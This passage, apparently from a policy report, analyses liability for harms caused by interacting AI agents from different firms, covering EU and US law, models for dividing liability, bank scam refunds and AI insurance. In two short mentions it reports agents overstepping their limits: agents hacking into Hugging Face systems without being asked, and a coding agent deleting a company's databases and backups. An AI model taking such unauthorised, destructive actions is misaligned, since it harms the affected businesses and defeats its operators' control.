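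| Rule | Effect on a case with several firms' agents |
|---|---|
| Software is a product, even when it runs in the cloud | The developer of a commercial agent is a manufacturer, including a firm that builds one for its own business |
| A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with this one | An agent can be defective because it handles other agents badly, even if it works well alone |
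| A manufacturer also answers for a defective component connected to its product, if it made, authorised or consented to the connection | A marketplace that presents a partner's agent as part of its service is probably covered |
| A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, or the court presumes a defect | The victim can obtain logs from the firms it sues, but needs national law to get them from anyone else |
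| If proof is excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely | The victim does not have to explain how the AI works, though the defendant can rebut the presumption |
| Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable | The victim can recover in full from one firm, even if an outsider also contributed |

The second rule comes closest in current law to recognising interaction harm. A victim could use it to argue that a purchasing agent should be able to handle the ambiguous reports it will foreseeably receive.

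The component rule is weaker when agents choose their own partners. According to the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. A developer who lets an agent find suppliers online would therefore probably not be liable for defects in the agents that it finds.

Under another recital, courts should presume that a product is defective if EU or national law requires it to log its operation and it has no means of doing so. A legal duty to keep handoff records would therefore strengthen victims' claims without any change to the Directive.

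Developers can still escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that could matter a great deal for groups of agents. However, the recitals state that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide whether the defence covers a surprising interaction between two firms' agents.

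The largest gap is in who can claim. The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the drug makers could not use it to recover their $10 million. A patient harmed by a spoiled dose could sue the maker of the medicine and, if an agent was also defective, that agent's manufacturer. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, so drivers who overpaid for petrol because of collusive pricing would get nothing under it.

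In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive for fault-based claims, which companies as well as individuals could have brought. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A business harmed by other firms' agents must therefore rely on each member state's negligence and contract law.

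### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued the first US appeals ruling on AI agents and computer-access law in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

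The appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. The law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that this means a person. They treated the assistant as a tool, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The design also mattered, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The assistant sends them screenshots from the user's computer, and they send back instructions.

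Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses how much the ruling leaves open. The ruling covers only the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, so Amazon can still try claims in tort or for breach of its terms of use. The result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. The court also decided only who would probably win.

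Amazon's case against Perplexity is still open. The appeals court left its earlier ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had dismissed parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed.

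The ruling may have little bearing on trade between companies, where agents often run on their owners' or developers' servers and contact other firms' servers directly. Extending it into a general rule that the user is responsible would be a mistake, because the user usually knows least about how an agent will behave towards other agents and has the least power to change it.

### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would change

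Current anti-hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system nobody asked it to enter, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to close this gap.

The bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* would make a company or person who knowingly runs an agent liable if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

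Any capable coding agent can probably hack to some degree, so most cases against developers would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Courts would also have to decide what it means for software to be reckless, since the word normally describes a person who ignores a known risk. Experts at the panel that Keith covered warned against automatically attributing criminal intent to a developer whose agent breaks the law.

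The bill would apply to both the developer and the deployer, which is useful when they are different firms. But it deals only with hacking, so it would not cover the spoiled medicines or collusive pricing. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### Contracts that move the loss

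While legislators try to put more responsibility on developers, some developers are using contracts to pass it to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Terms tailored to agents are still uncommon. The law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed several agent platforms' contracts and found that most had only standard disclaimers (*What Are Agentic AI Systems?*).

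Even standard contract terms can greatly change who bears a loss. Suppose the storage contract caps the company's liability at $1 million, and the marketplace's terms cap its liability at the $2,000 fee it charged. The drug makers recover $1 million from the storage company, which leaves them $9 million short. The storage company recovers $2,000 from the marketplace.

The drug makers never accepted the marketplace's terms, however, so its cap does not bind them. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that such allocations "do not bind consumers or regulators". The drug makers can sue the marketplace for the remaining $9 million if they can prove it was negligent. Likewise, under the EU Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes a person injured by its product. The Directive does let a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company whose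 component it uses, but such an agreement does not change the victim's rights.

The customer may still pay in the end. Many terms of use include an indemnity, which is the customer's promise to reimburse the provider for outsiders' claims. If the marketplace's terms have one and a court enforces it, the marketplace could pay the drug makers $9 million and then demand it back from the storage company, which thought it had capped its exposure at $1 million. If the storage company cannot pay, the marketplace bears the loss.

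### Making the agent itself liable

Proposals in Argentina and Delaware would give AI agents a form of legal personhood, so that an agent could own assets, make contracts and be sued, as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament had already asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea.

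Legal personhood for an AI agent would give victims one clear defendant, even if the agent has several developers and its owner is hard to trace. The agent could pay damages from its own funds or insurance.

The main objection to making agents legal persons is that it would shield their owners. Suppose a firm sets up its trading agent as a separate legal person with $50,000 and regularly withdraws the profits. If the agent causes a $10 million loss, the victims get at most $50,000 unless a court disregards the separation, which courts rarely do. Firms can already try this with a subsidiary, but a subsidiary has human directors with legal duties. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance to cover likely losses, but they could require the same of the agent's owner, and then personhood would add little for the victims.

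### Does existing law suffice?

Defenders of existing law point out that an autonomous agent still has companies behind it. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) endorse a Stanford white paper's argument that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility. Courts divided losses among several careless firms long before AI. In the medicines case, the drug makers have a good claim against the storage company, and business customers can negotiate better caps once they understand the risk.

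Courts can also raise the standard of care without waiting for a legislature. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly decide that a careful marketplace would check whether its users' agents interpret each field the same way, and failing to prevent the interaction harm with such a check would then be ordinary negligence.

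Critics reply that this works only if the right cases reach court. Firms often settle in private, so other firms have no ruling to learn from. Without handoff records, many victims could not bring a case. Some harms are also too small to sue over. A driver who overpays a few euros for petrol will not hire a lawyer, and the pricing may be legal anyway.

The critics are right about those harms, but existing law can probably deal with a large loss that falls on one victim, if a firm was careless and the records survive. It fails when every firm took reasonable care by the standards of the day, when nobody can reconstruct the handoffs between agents, or when the loss is spread thinly over many people. The first problem is the easiest to reduce. If regulators or a standards body made it normal practice to test handoffs, a victim could use skipped tests as evidence that a firm was careless.

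## Dividing liability so that firms have reason to cooperate

Where existing law leaves a shared loss in dispute, a legislature can decide by statute who pays, and that decision affects how firms behave before any loss occurs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard result from economics to AI agents. If several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them bearing none of the loss gives that party reason to spend too little on prevention. The same work finds that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately.

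Legislators have five main options. To compare them in the spoiled medicines case, suppose a court finds three firms careless and assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the storage company, 40 per cent to the marketplace and 20 per cent to the supplier, which is bankrupt.

| Rule | What the drug makers recover |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10 million from the marketplace or the storage company, which can then seek contributions |
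| Proportionate liability | $8 million, because nobody covers the supplier's share |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer or deployer | $10 million from the marketplace, unless it proves that others were responsible |
| One designated payer with recourse | $10 million from the firm or insurer that the statute names, which can then claim against the others |
| Joint liability of firms that supply one technical unit | $10 million from any firm in the unit, even if nobody can tell whose part failed |

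### A safeguard that needs two firms

Suppose two firms' agents trade with each other, and there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a $10 million loss to someone else. The expected loss is $2 million a year. Each firm can spend $0.6 million a year on a safeguard that works only if both adopt it, such as a joint check of what every message field means. If both do, the chance of a loss falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to $0.5 million. The safeguard is worth having because the firms together spend $1.2 million a year to prevent $1.5 million of expected losses.

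The table shows what one firm expects to pay each year, in millions of dollars, including the safeguard if it adopts it.

| Rule | Both act | Neither acts | Only this firm acts | Only the other acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 50% share | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Strict liability, 20% share | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Strict liability, 80% share | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Strict liability, each firm pays the whole loss | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
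| Negligence, careless firms share equally | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Careless firms pay, or both if neither was careless | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Under an equal split with strict liability, both firms do best if both act. But a firm that acts alone pays $1.6 million, so neither wants to go first. Both acting and neither acting are therefore stable outcomes. Economists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan. If *p* is the chance that the other firm acts, acting costs 0.85*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*) million dollars. This is less than the $1.0 million cost of not acting only when *p* is above 0.8, so each firm has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will act. An auditor could provide that assurance by confirming that the other firm has installed the safeguard.

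An 80:20 split rules out the outcome in which both firms act. The firm with the 20 per cent share pays $0.7 million if both act and $0.4 million if it does nothing. It therefore does nothing, and its partner has no reason to act alone. A firm with share *s* will join in only if 0.6 + 0.5*s* is less than 2.0*s*, which requires a share above 40 per cent. If the split is more uneven than 60:40, the firms will not adopt this safeguard, even if the split accurately reflects their fault.

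The firms could fix this by contract. If both act, the 80 per cent firm saves $0.6 million and the other loses $0.3 million, so both are better off if the first pays the second an amount between those figures. Two companies with a long relationship might well agree on such a payment. But when an orchestrating agent picks a supplier a minute after receiving an order, nobody has time to negotiate, so the marketplace would have to write such payments into its terms for everyone.

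### Why no split gives everyone the right incentive

The right percentages would not solve the whole problem. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works. Their shares must add up to what the team produces, which Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls budget balance. Each member would work hard enough only if he kept the full value of what his extra effort produced, and they cannot all do that when they share the same output.

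If firm *i* bears a share *s*ᵢ of every loss, and the shares add up to 1, the firm will spend another dollar on care only if that dollar cuts the total expected loss by at least 1/*s*ᵢ dollars. Two firms with equal shares will both skip a precaution that saves $1.50 per dollar spent, although society would benefit from it. With ten firms sharing equally, a precaution has to save at least $10 per dollar spent before any of them will pay for it alone.

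Holmstrom's answer is to bring in an outsider so that the payments no longer have to balance. Each firm could pay the full loss, with the victim compensated once and the surplus going to the state. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes a related rule that charges each firm for the extra damage it caused, so the total can exceed the victim's loss. In the two-firm case, charging each firm the full loss lowers the confidence it needs in its partner from 80 to 40 per cent, but does not remove the bad outcome, because a firm that acts alone still pays more than one that does nothing. It would also give firms a strong motive to hide losses or to settle quietly with victims before the state could collect its part.

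### Making the safeguard the standard of care

A negligence rule can do better because what a firm pays depends on its own conduct as well as on the loss. Suppose the law treats this safeguard as the standard of care. A firm that adopts it pays $0.6 million and owes no damages. A firm that doesn't expects to pay $1.0 million if its partner was also careless, and $2.0 million if it alone was careless. Adopting the safeguard is cheaper whatever the partner does, so neither firm has to trust the other. However, the victim bears the remaining $0.5 million of expected losses.

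Kornhauser and Revesz use the example of two firms that dump waste at one landfill. If the court sets the standard of care correctly and both firms can pay, joint and several liability leads both to meet that standard. Proportionate liability may not, because a careless firm pays only its own share and the victim cannot recover the rest from a firm that was careful. With an 80:20 split, the smaller firm would expect to pay $0.4 million for ignoring the standard, which is less than the safeguard costs. Under joint and several liability, it would expect to pay $2.0 million if it alone was careless. It can also expect the larger firm to be careful, because carelessness would cost that firm at least $1.6 million.

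Sometimes only one firm needs to take care, as when either of two agents could catch a bad address. According to Dillbary, *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) showed that in such cases a court can hold both firms liable at first, then let one recover everything from the firm that could have prevented the harm more cheaply. This saves the cost of a redundant precaution.

When a safeguard requires both firms to act, each can still argue that it could not have put the safeguard in place alone, as in the medicines case. A statute therefore has to rule out that excuse and define the duty in advance.

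An audit standard would help courts divide liability. It could require two firms to pass a joint test of their handoffs before their agents trade, and a court could easily see who had skipped it. Holmström (2016) explains the economic reason for using such evidence in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. An extra signal improves incentives only if it carries information about what someone did beyond what the result reveals. A court can learn much more about which firm was careless from test reports and handoff logs than from a spoiled shipment alone.

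Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, propose a rule that would also cover the victim's remaining loss. Only the careless firms pay, unless no firm was careless, in which case all the firms that caused the harm share the bill. The last row of the table applies this rule to the two firms. Acting is still the cheaper choice in every case, and the victim recovers everything. Of the rules compared here, this one fits interaction harm best, because such harm can occur even when every firm has been careful. Applying it still requires handoff records to establish which firms' agents took part.

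### Where that approach breaks down

Courts sometimes mistakenly let careless firms off. Suppose that when both firms skipped the safeguard, the court reaches the same verdict on both. If courts let careless firms off more than 40 per cent of the time, a firm that expects its partner to skip the safeguard will skip it too, and the stag hunt returns. If the rate exceeds 70 per cent, neither firm has any reason to use the safeguard.

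Lax audits would do similar damage. If a firm could escape all liability by passing an audit as unreliable as those under Gujarat's old system, auditors would in effect be selling immunity. Skipping a test should count heavily against a firm, but passing one should be evidence of care that a victim can rebut.

Firms may also spend too much on precautions. Guttel and colleagues describe two factories on a lake, each of which can buy a filter for $6. Pollution causes $10 of harm in total whether it comes from one factory or both, so preventing it takes both filters and costs $12, which is more than the harm itself. But if one factory installs a filter, the other becomes liable for the whole $10 and installs one too. Changing how liability is shared doesn't help, because a factory with a filter owes nothing. Guttel and colleagues suggest a defence for firms whose precautions became worthwhile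 only because another firm had overinvested. For AI agents, it seems simpler to limit the expensive joint tests, as suggested earlier.

Insolvency is harder to deal with. If one of the two firms in the earlier example of an equal split under strict liability has only $1 million in assets, it expects to lose just $0.2 million a year by doing nothing, so it will not spend $0.6 million on its safeguard. Under proportionate liability, its partner expects to pay $1.0 million a year and would not pay for both safeguards, because that would raise its total to $1.45 million. Under joint liability, the partner would owe $9 million after a loss, or $1.8 million a year on average, and paying for both safeguards would reduce its total to $1.65 million. The partner therefore has a reason to finance the weaker firm's precautions or to stop dealing with it.

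That works only if the partner has more than $8 million to lose. Kornhauser and Revesz call the danger a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent too. Joint liability makes this more likely because it increases the amount the other firm may owe. They conclude that neither joint nor proportionate liability is always better, and that for deterrence the choice depends on how much the defendants can pay.

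### Whom the victim should be able to sue

The main argument for proportionate liability is fairness to defendants. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 loss for which one firm is 25 per cent at fault and another 75 per cent. The victim has an independent 50 per cent chance of winning against each. Under joint liability, the first firm expects to pay $31.25 and the second $43.75, so the first pays more than two thirds as much as the second despite being only a third as much at fault. Joint liability also discourages settlement when the claims are independent, but it can encourage settlement when they are likely to succeed or fail together, as they might if both depended on one shared message format.

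The fairness argument has had political success. Nearly 40 US states have amended their rules on multiple wrongdoers, mainly to replace joint with proportionate liability, according to Guttel and colleagues. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) traces the movement to the 1980s, when joint liability, wider use of strict liability and damage that was hard to forecast produced unexpectedly large environmental bills. Insurers stopped covering such damage and banks became reluctant to lend. A harsh rule for AI agents could lead insurers and banks to react the same way. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions already divides fault proportionately between developers and deployers for certain discrimination claims.

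Proportionate liability depends on percentages that courts can trust, and a mock-jury study gives reason to doubt them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in short cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping or the deletion of business data. About 36 per cent of them put some of the fault on the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and had to reassign its share. In 71 of 97 such responses, they moved at least part of that share to the victim or the person using the AI rather than to the company that deployed it. In 26 of 95, the victim or user received more than they would have if the AI's share had been split among the other parties in proportion to their original shares.

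These participants read brief descriptions alone, without lawyers or deliberation, so real juries may decide differently. Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect a victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, because courts would still deduct the victim's share of the blame from the damages.

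Srinivasan suggests another option, a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. This gives the victim an obvious defendant and gives the developer a reason to keep good records, which it would need to rebut the presumption. In many cases, though, the deployer would be the better target, because it runs the service, sees the traffic and can hold a transaction. The marketplace in the medicines case was both developer and deployer. A presumption that nobody can rebut in practice also puts the whole loss on one firm, and as the two-firm case shows, this can leave the others with no reason to do their part. In the open environment, two agents may deal directly without an orchestrator, so the presumption would not apply.

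### Treating several suppliers as one

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed a different solution in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). It applies when firms cooperate, under a contract or something similar, to supply different parts of one "commercial and technological unit". If a victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but not which part, all the firms are jointly liable.

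In the group's example, a burglar alarm from one company runs in a smart home system from a second, on a platform from a third. The alarm fails to alert the police during a burglary. The homeowner can rule out the installer but cannot tell which of the three companies' products failed, and may recover full compensation from any of them. The internet provider is normally outside the unit, because the system works with any connection. A court would consider whether the firms market their products together, how much the parts depend on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

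The expert group's reasoning applies well to AI agents. A victim should not be worse off because several companies supplied what one company could have. Without such a rule, firms might split a product into nominally independent parts to obscure who is responsible. The suppliers are also best placed to control how their parts interact and to agree in advance on who pays. If an outside firm has paid the victim, it too can recover the unit's combined share from any one member, and the members then divide that amount among themselves.

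In the medicines case, a transport agent that the marketplace offered under its own brand would probably belong to the same unit as the orchestrating agent. It is unclear whether the supplier would belong, because it used the marketplace's format but was one of many interchangeable sellers. The storage company's agent was a customer, so it would probably fall outside the unit. A bigger difficulty is that some part of the unit must have failed in a way that creates liability, and possibly none did. Legislators could fix this by treating a mismatch between two members' products as a failure of the unit itself.

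*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests company law as a model for groups of agents, since a firm is liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. But a group of agents that exists for two days lacks a firm's assets and managers. The expert group's rule has the advantage of making existing companies pay.

### One firm pays first

Some laws decide in advance who must compensate the victim and leave fault to be settled later. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer compensates the victim. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect, and an insurer that handles many such claims is better placed to prove one. The scheme has had little use so far, so nobody yet knows how often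 insurers will recover their money.

International aviation has much more experience with dividing liability. The Montreal Convention of 1999 makes an airline liable when an accident on board, or during boarding or disembarking, kills or injures a passenger. For damages up to about 152,000 special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $200,000, the airline cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Above that, it must pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame. The airline keeps any right to recover from others, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, and governments must require it to carry adequate insurance.

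The Convention also lets a passenger who buys a ticket from one airline and flies with another claim against either. A similar rule would let a customer claim against the firm it dealt with or the firm whose agent did the work. The rule would help only people with a contract somewhere in the chain, so it would not have helped the drug makers, who had no contract with the marketplace or the supplier.

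Liability caps also need to be set carefully. The Convention limits compensation for cargo to 26 special drawing rights per kilogram unless the sender declares a higher value and pays any extra charge. For two tonnes of medicines worth $10 million, the limit would be about $70,000. A cap that low makes sense when owners can easily insure their own goods, but it gives the carrier little reason to protect the most valuable goods.

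A designated payer works for AI agents only if the victim can find out whose agent was involved, which an agent registry could allow. The payer also has to recover money from the other firms often enough to keep them careful. Under a useful proposal from the EU expert group, an operator that has to pay because a product kept no logs could recover the money from the producer that failed to build logging in.

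### What happened when banks had to split refunds

Since October 2024, the UK has required banks to share the cost of authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. The victim's bank must refund eligible losses of up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money must cover half of the refund. Receiving banks generally paid nothing before. The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

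Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, covers the rule's first year. Losses were about 21 per cent below their 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. Victims recovered 65 per cent of what they lost, up from 54 per cent. The rule applied to every bank at once, so the evaluators had no control group. They credit the rule with much of the fall because losses dropped most at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, and because firms made the biggest changes where their liability had grown most. One firm's chief executive led a review of its fraud controls after seeing how much the firm might owe.

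The net benefit is less certain. Banks and other payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. Scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, grew by £39 million a year. If the rule caused all of that growth, and if scams that take longer to surface fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

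Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) say the scheme pays for scams without stopping them. Refunds reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). But that figure covers claims that banks closed in the quarter, sometimes long after the scam, so it doesn't contradict the evaluation.

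The most relevant finding for AI agents is that banks improved their own controls, and some worked together more closely on individual cases, but real-time data sharing made much less progress. Such sharing becomes valuable only once most firms take part, it costs small firms relatively more, and efforts to make it mandatory have stalled. This is what the two-firm case would predict. An equal split can get each firm to take measures that benefit it even if it acts alone, but a shared system also needs a convenor or a mandate.

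The split also left out online platforms and telecoms companies, which could have helped but pay no part of the refunds. By value, 30 per cent of these losses start on online platforms and another 31 per cent start with phone calls or texts. A rule for AI agents that covered only buyers and sellers would make the same mistake by leaving out the marketplace between them.

### Protecting firms that log and disclose

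Shared liability can make firms secretive. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together harms their cooperation. Dividing damages by relative fault compares firms in the same way, so each gains if the evidence points to another firm.

Suppose a firm discovers that its agent misreads a common field, which creates a 10 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. If it keeps quiet, a court has perhaps a one in five chance of tracing the loss to it, so it expects to pay $0.2 million. If it warns its partners, the chance of a loss falls to 2 per cent, but the warning proves that it knew about the flaw. If that proof makes it certain to lose in court, it still expects to pay $0.2 million. It therefore gains nothing from a warning that would cut victims' expected losses by $0.8 million.

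A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if the firm takes certain steps. If courts could not use the warning as proof of fault, the firm would expect to pay only $0.04 million after giving it. US courts already apply a similar principle to repairs made after an accident, which a victim generally cannot cite as proof of negligence. Ohio went further in 2018 by giving companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches.

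Ohio's approach is riskier for AI agents, because a firm could keep perfect logs, disclose everything and still leave a known flaw in place while victims bore the loss. The EU expert group's approach instead penalizes a firm that has no logs or refuses the victim reasonable access to them. The court presumes whatever the missing records would have helped to prove. This encourages record-keeping without taking anything from victims.

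A sensible law would combine that presumption with narrow protection for warnings. The protection should cover the warning but not the handoff records, which victims need. It should apply only if the firm gives the warning within a few days of finding the flaw, and it should end if the firm fails to fix its own part. It should not cover prices or bargaining plans.

Legislators could also reward prompt warnings. A careless firm that gave one would owe only its own share of a loss, while careless firms that stayed silent would remain jointly liable for the rest. If a firm went bankrupt, the silent firms would be the first to cover its share. If every solvent firm had given a warning, the victim would bear the bankrupt firm's share, unless insurance or a common fund covered it.

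## Insuring losses too large or too widespread for one firm

A court can order a firm with $1 million in assets to pay $10 million, but the victim will not receive the full amount. Insurance normally fills this gap by collecting a small premium from many firms and paying for the few that have a loss each year. This works only if losses are mostly independent, but agents that share a model, tool or message format can fail together.

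### When one flaw hits everyone

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It expects 100 claims a year, totalling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, so the yearly total almost always falls between $7 million and $13 million.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms run agents on the same model, and the only danger is a flaw in that model. Each firm's risk is still 1 per cent, and the expected loss is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

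To pay claims, the insurer needs about $3 million of capital on top of its premiums in the first case and $990 million in the second. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year on that capital, the premium per firm is about $1,020 in the first case and about $8,900 in the second, although the expected loss is $1,000 in both. Most firms would not buy at the higher price. An insurer that charged less and held less capital would go bankrupt when all its customers claimed at once.

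Real AI risk lies somewhere between these cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, reports that three model providers account for over 80 per cent of business use. A failure at one of them could hit many firms at once, as could a cloud outage or a court ruling that widens liability. Firms can reduce the danger, for example by keeping a backup model from another provider. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in one widely used model.

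### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it sits in ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers are now making their policies explicit about AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, released optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. It applies to any trained system that can create "content or responses", which probably includes most of today's agents. If the marketplace in the medicines case had a policy with this exclusion, its insurer would have a good argument for refusing to pay for the spoiled stock.

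The insurer WR Berkley has proposed wording that would bar claims tied to any use of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October 2026 that such exclusions would cause more disputes, and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

Cyber insurers have moved the other way and often cover AI explicitly. But a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Insurers also tend to write these policies for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent used a valid access token to delete the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, without anyone breaking in.

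A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re's policy covers model errors up to $50 million, enough to pay for the medicines five times over. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars in cover, but the head of the AI insurer Testudo says cover on that scale does not exist.

Insurers often run simulated tests before they agree to cover an AI system, which amounts to an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has its own standard for agents, with quarterly performance tests. An insurer has a better incentive to test carefully than an auditor hired by the firm, because the insurer pays if a bad agent passes. But if its policy excludes failures that hit many customers at once, it has no financial reason to test for them.

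Trout and colleagues nevertheless recommend excluding failures of the underlying model for now, since no single customer can control them. They admit that without good logs, nobody may be able to tell a model's error from a customer's faulty configuration. Policies also need to define what counts as a single loss. Suppose the marketplace's ambiguous "deadline" field ruins 50 shipments worth $1 million each, and its policy pays up to $1 million per event. The insurer owes $1 million if the policy treats the ambiguous field as one event, but $50 million if it treats each ruined shipment as a separate event. Trout and colleagues still consider it an open question how policies should treat harm that emerges from many agents' interactions.

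### Charging every nuclear operator for one accident

US nuclear power has long had a way to spread one firm's catastrophe across an industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a reactor takes on all liability to the public for an accident, and after a severe release it gives up most legal defences. Compensation comes in layers, with current amounts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

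| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private insurers, for a premium that averages about $1.5 million per site a year | $500 million |
| 2 | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 3 | The same owners, through a 5 per cent surcharge | $0.75 billion |
| 4 | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would split the other $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor, even for reactors a thousand miles away. Owners pay only after an accident, so nobody has to keep $15 billion idle. But an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the maximum charge would take almost seven years to collect. Some owners might also be unable to pay, a concern the environmental group Riverkeeper (2011) raised after companies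 moved plants into thinly funded subsidiaries.

Nobody has yet had to use the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million.

Copying the nuclear insurance pool for AI agents would cause a problem, because each owner pays the same amount per reactor regardless of who caused the accident. A careless nuclear operator still has a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, since it would lose its own plant. A firm whose AI agent ruins someone else's medicines has no comparable loss, so an AI pool would have to charge careless firms more.

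The nuclear scheme also relies on 94 sound reactors to pay for one damaged reactor. If 10,000 firms in a pool each lose $100,000 because of the same flaw, the pool can only charge each firm $100,000 to cover its own loss. Covering correlated failures therefore takes money from outside the affected group. One source is catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, but these make up only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. The rest has to come from firms that use other models or from the government.

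### Whether shared exposure made operators police one another

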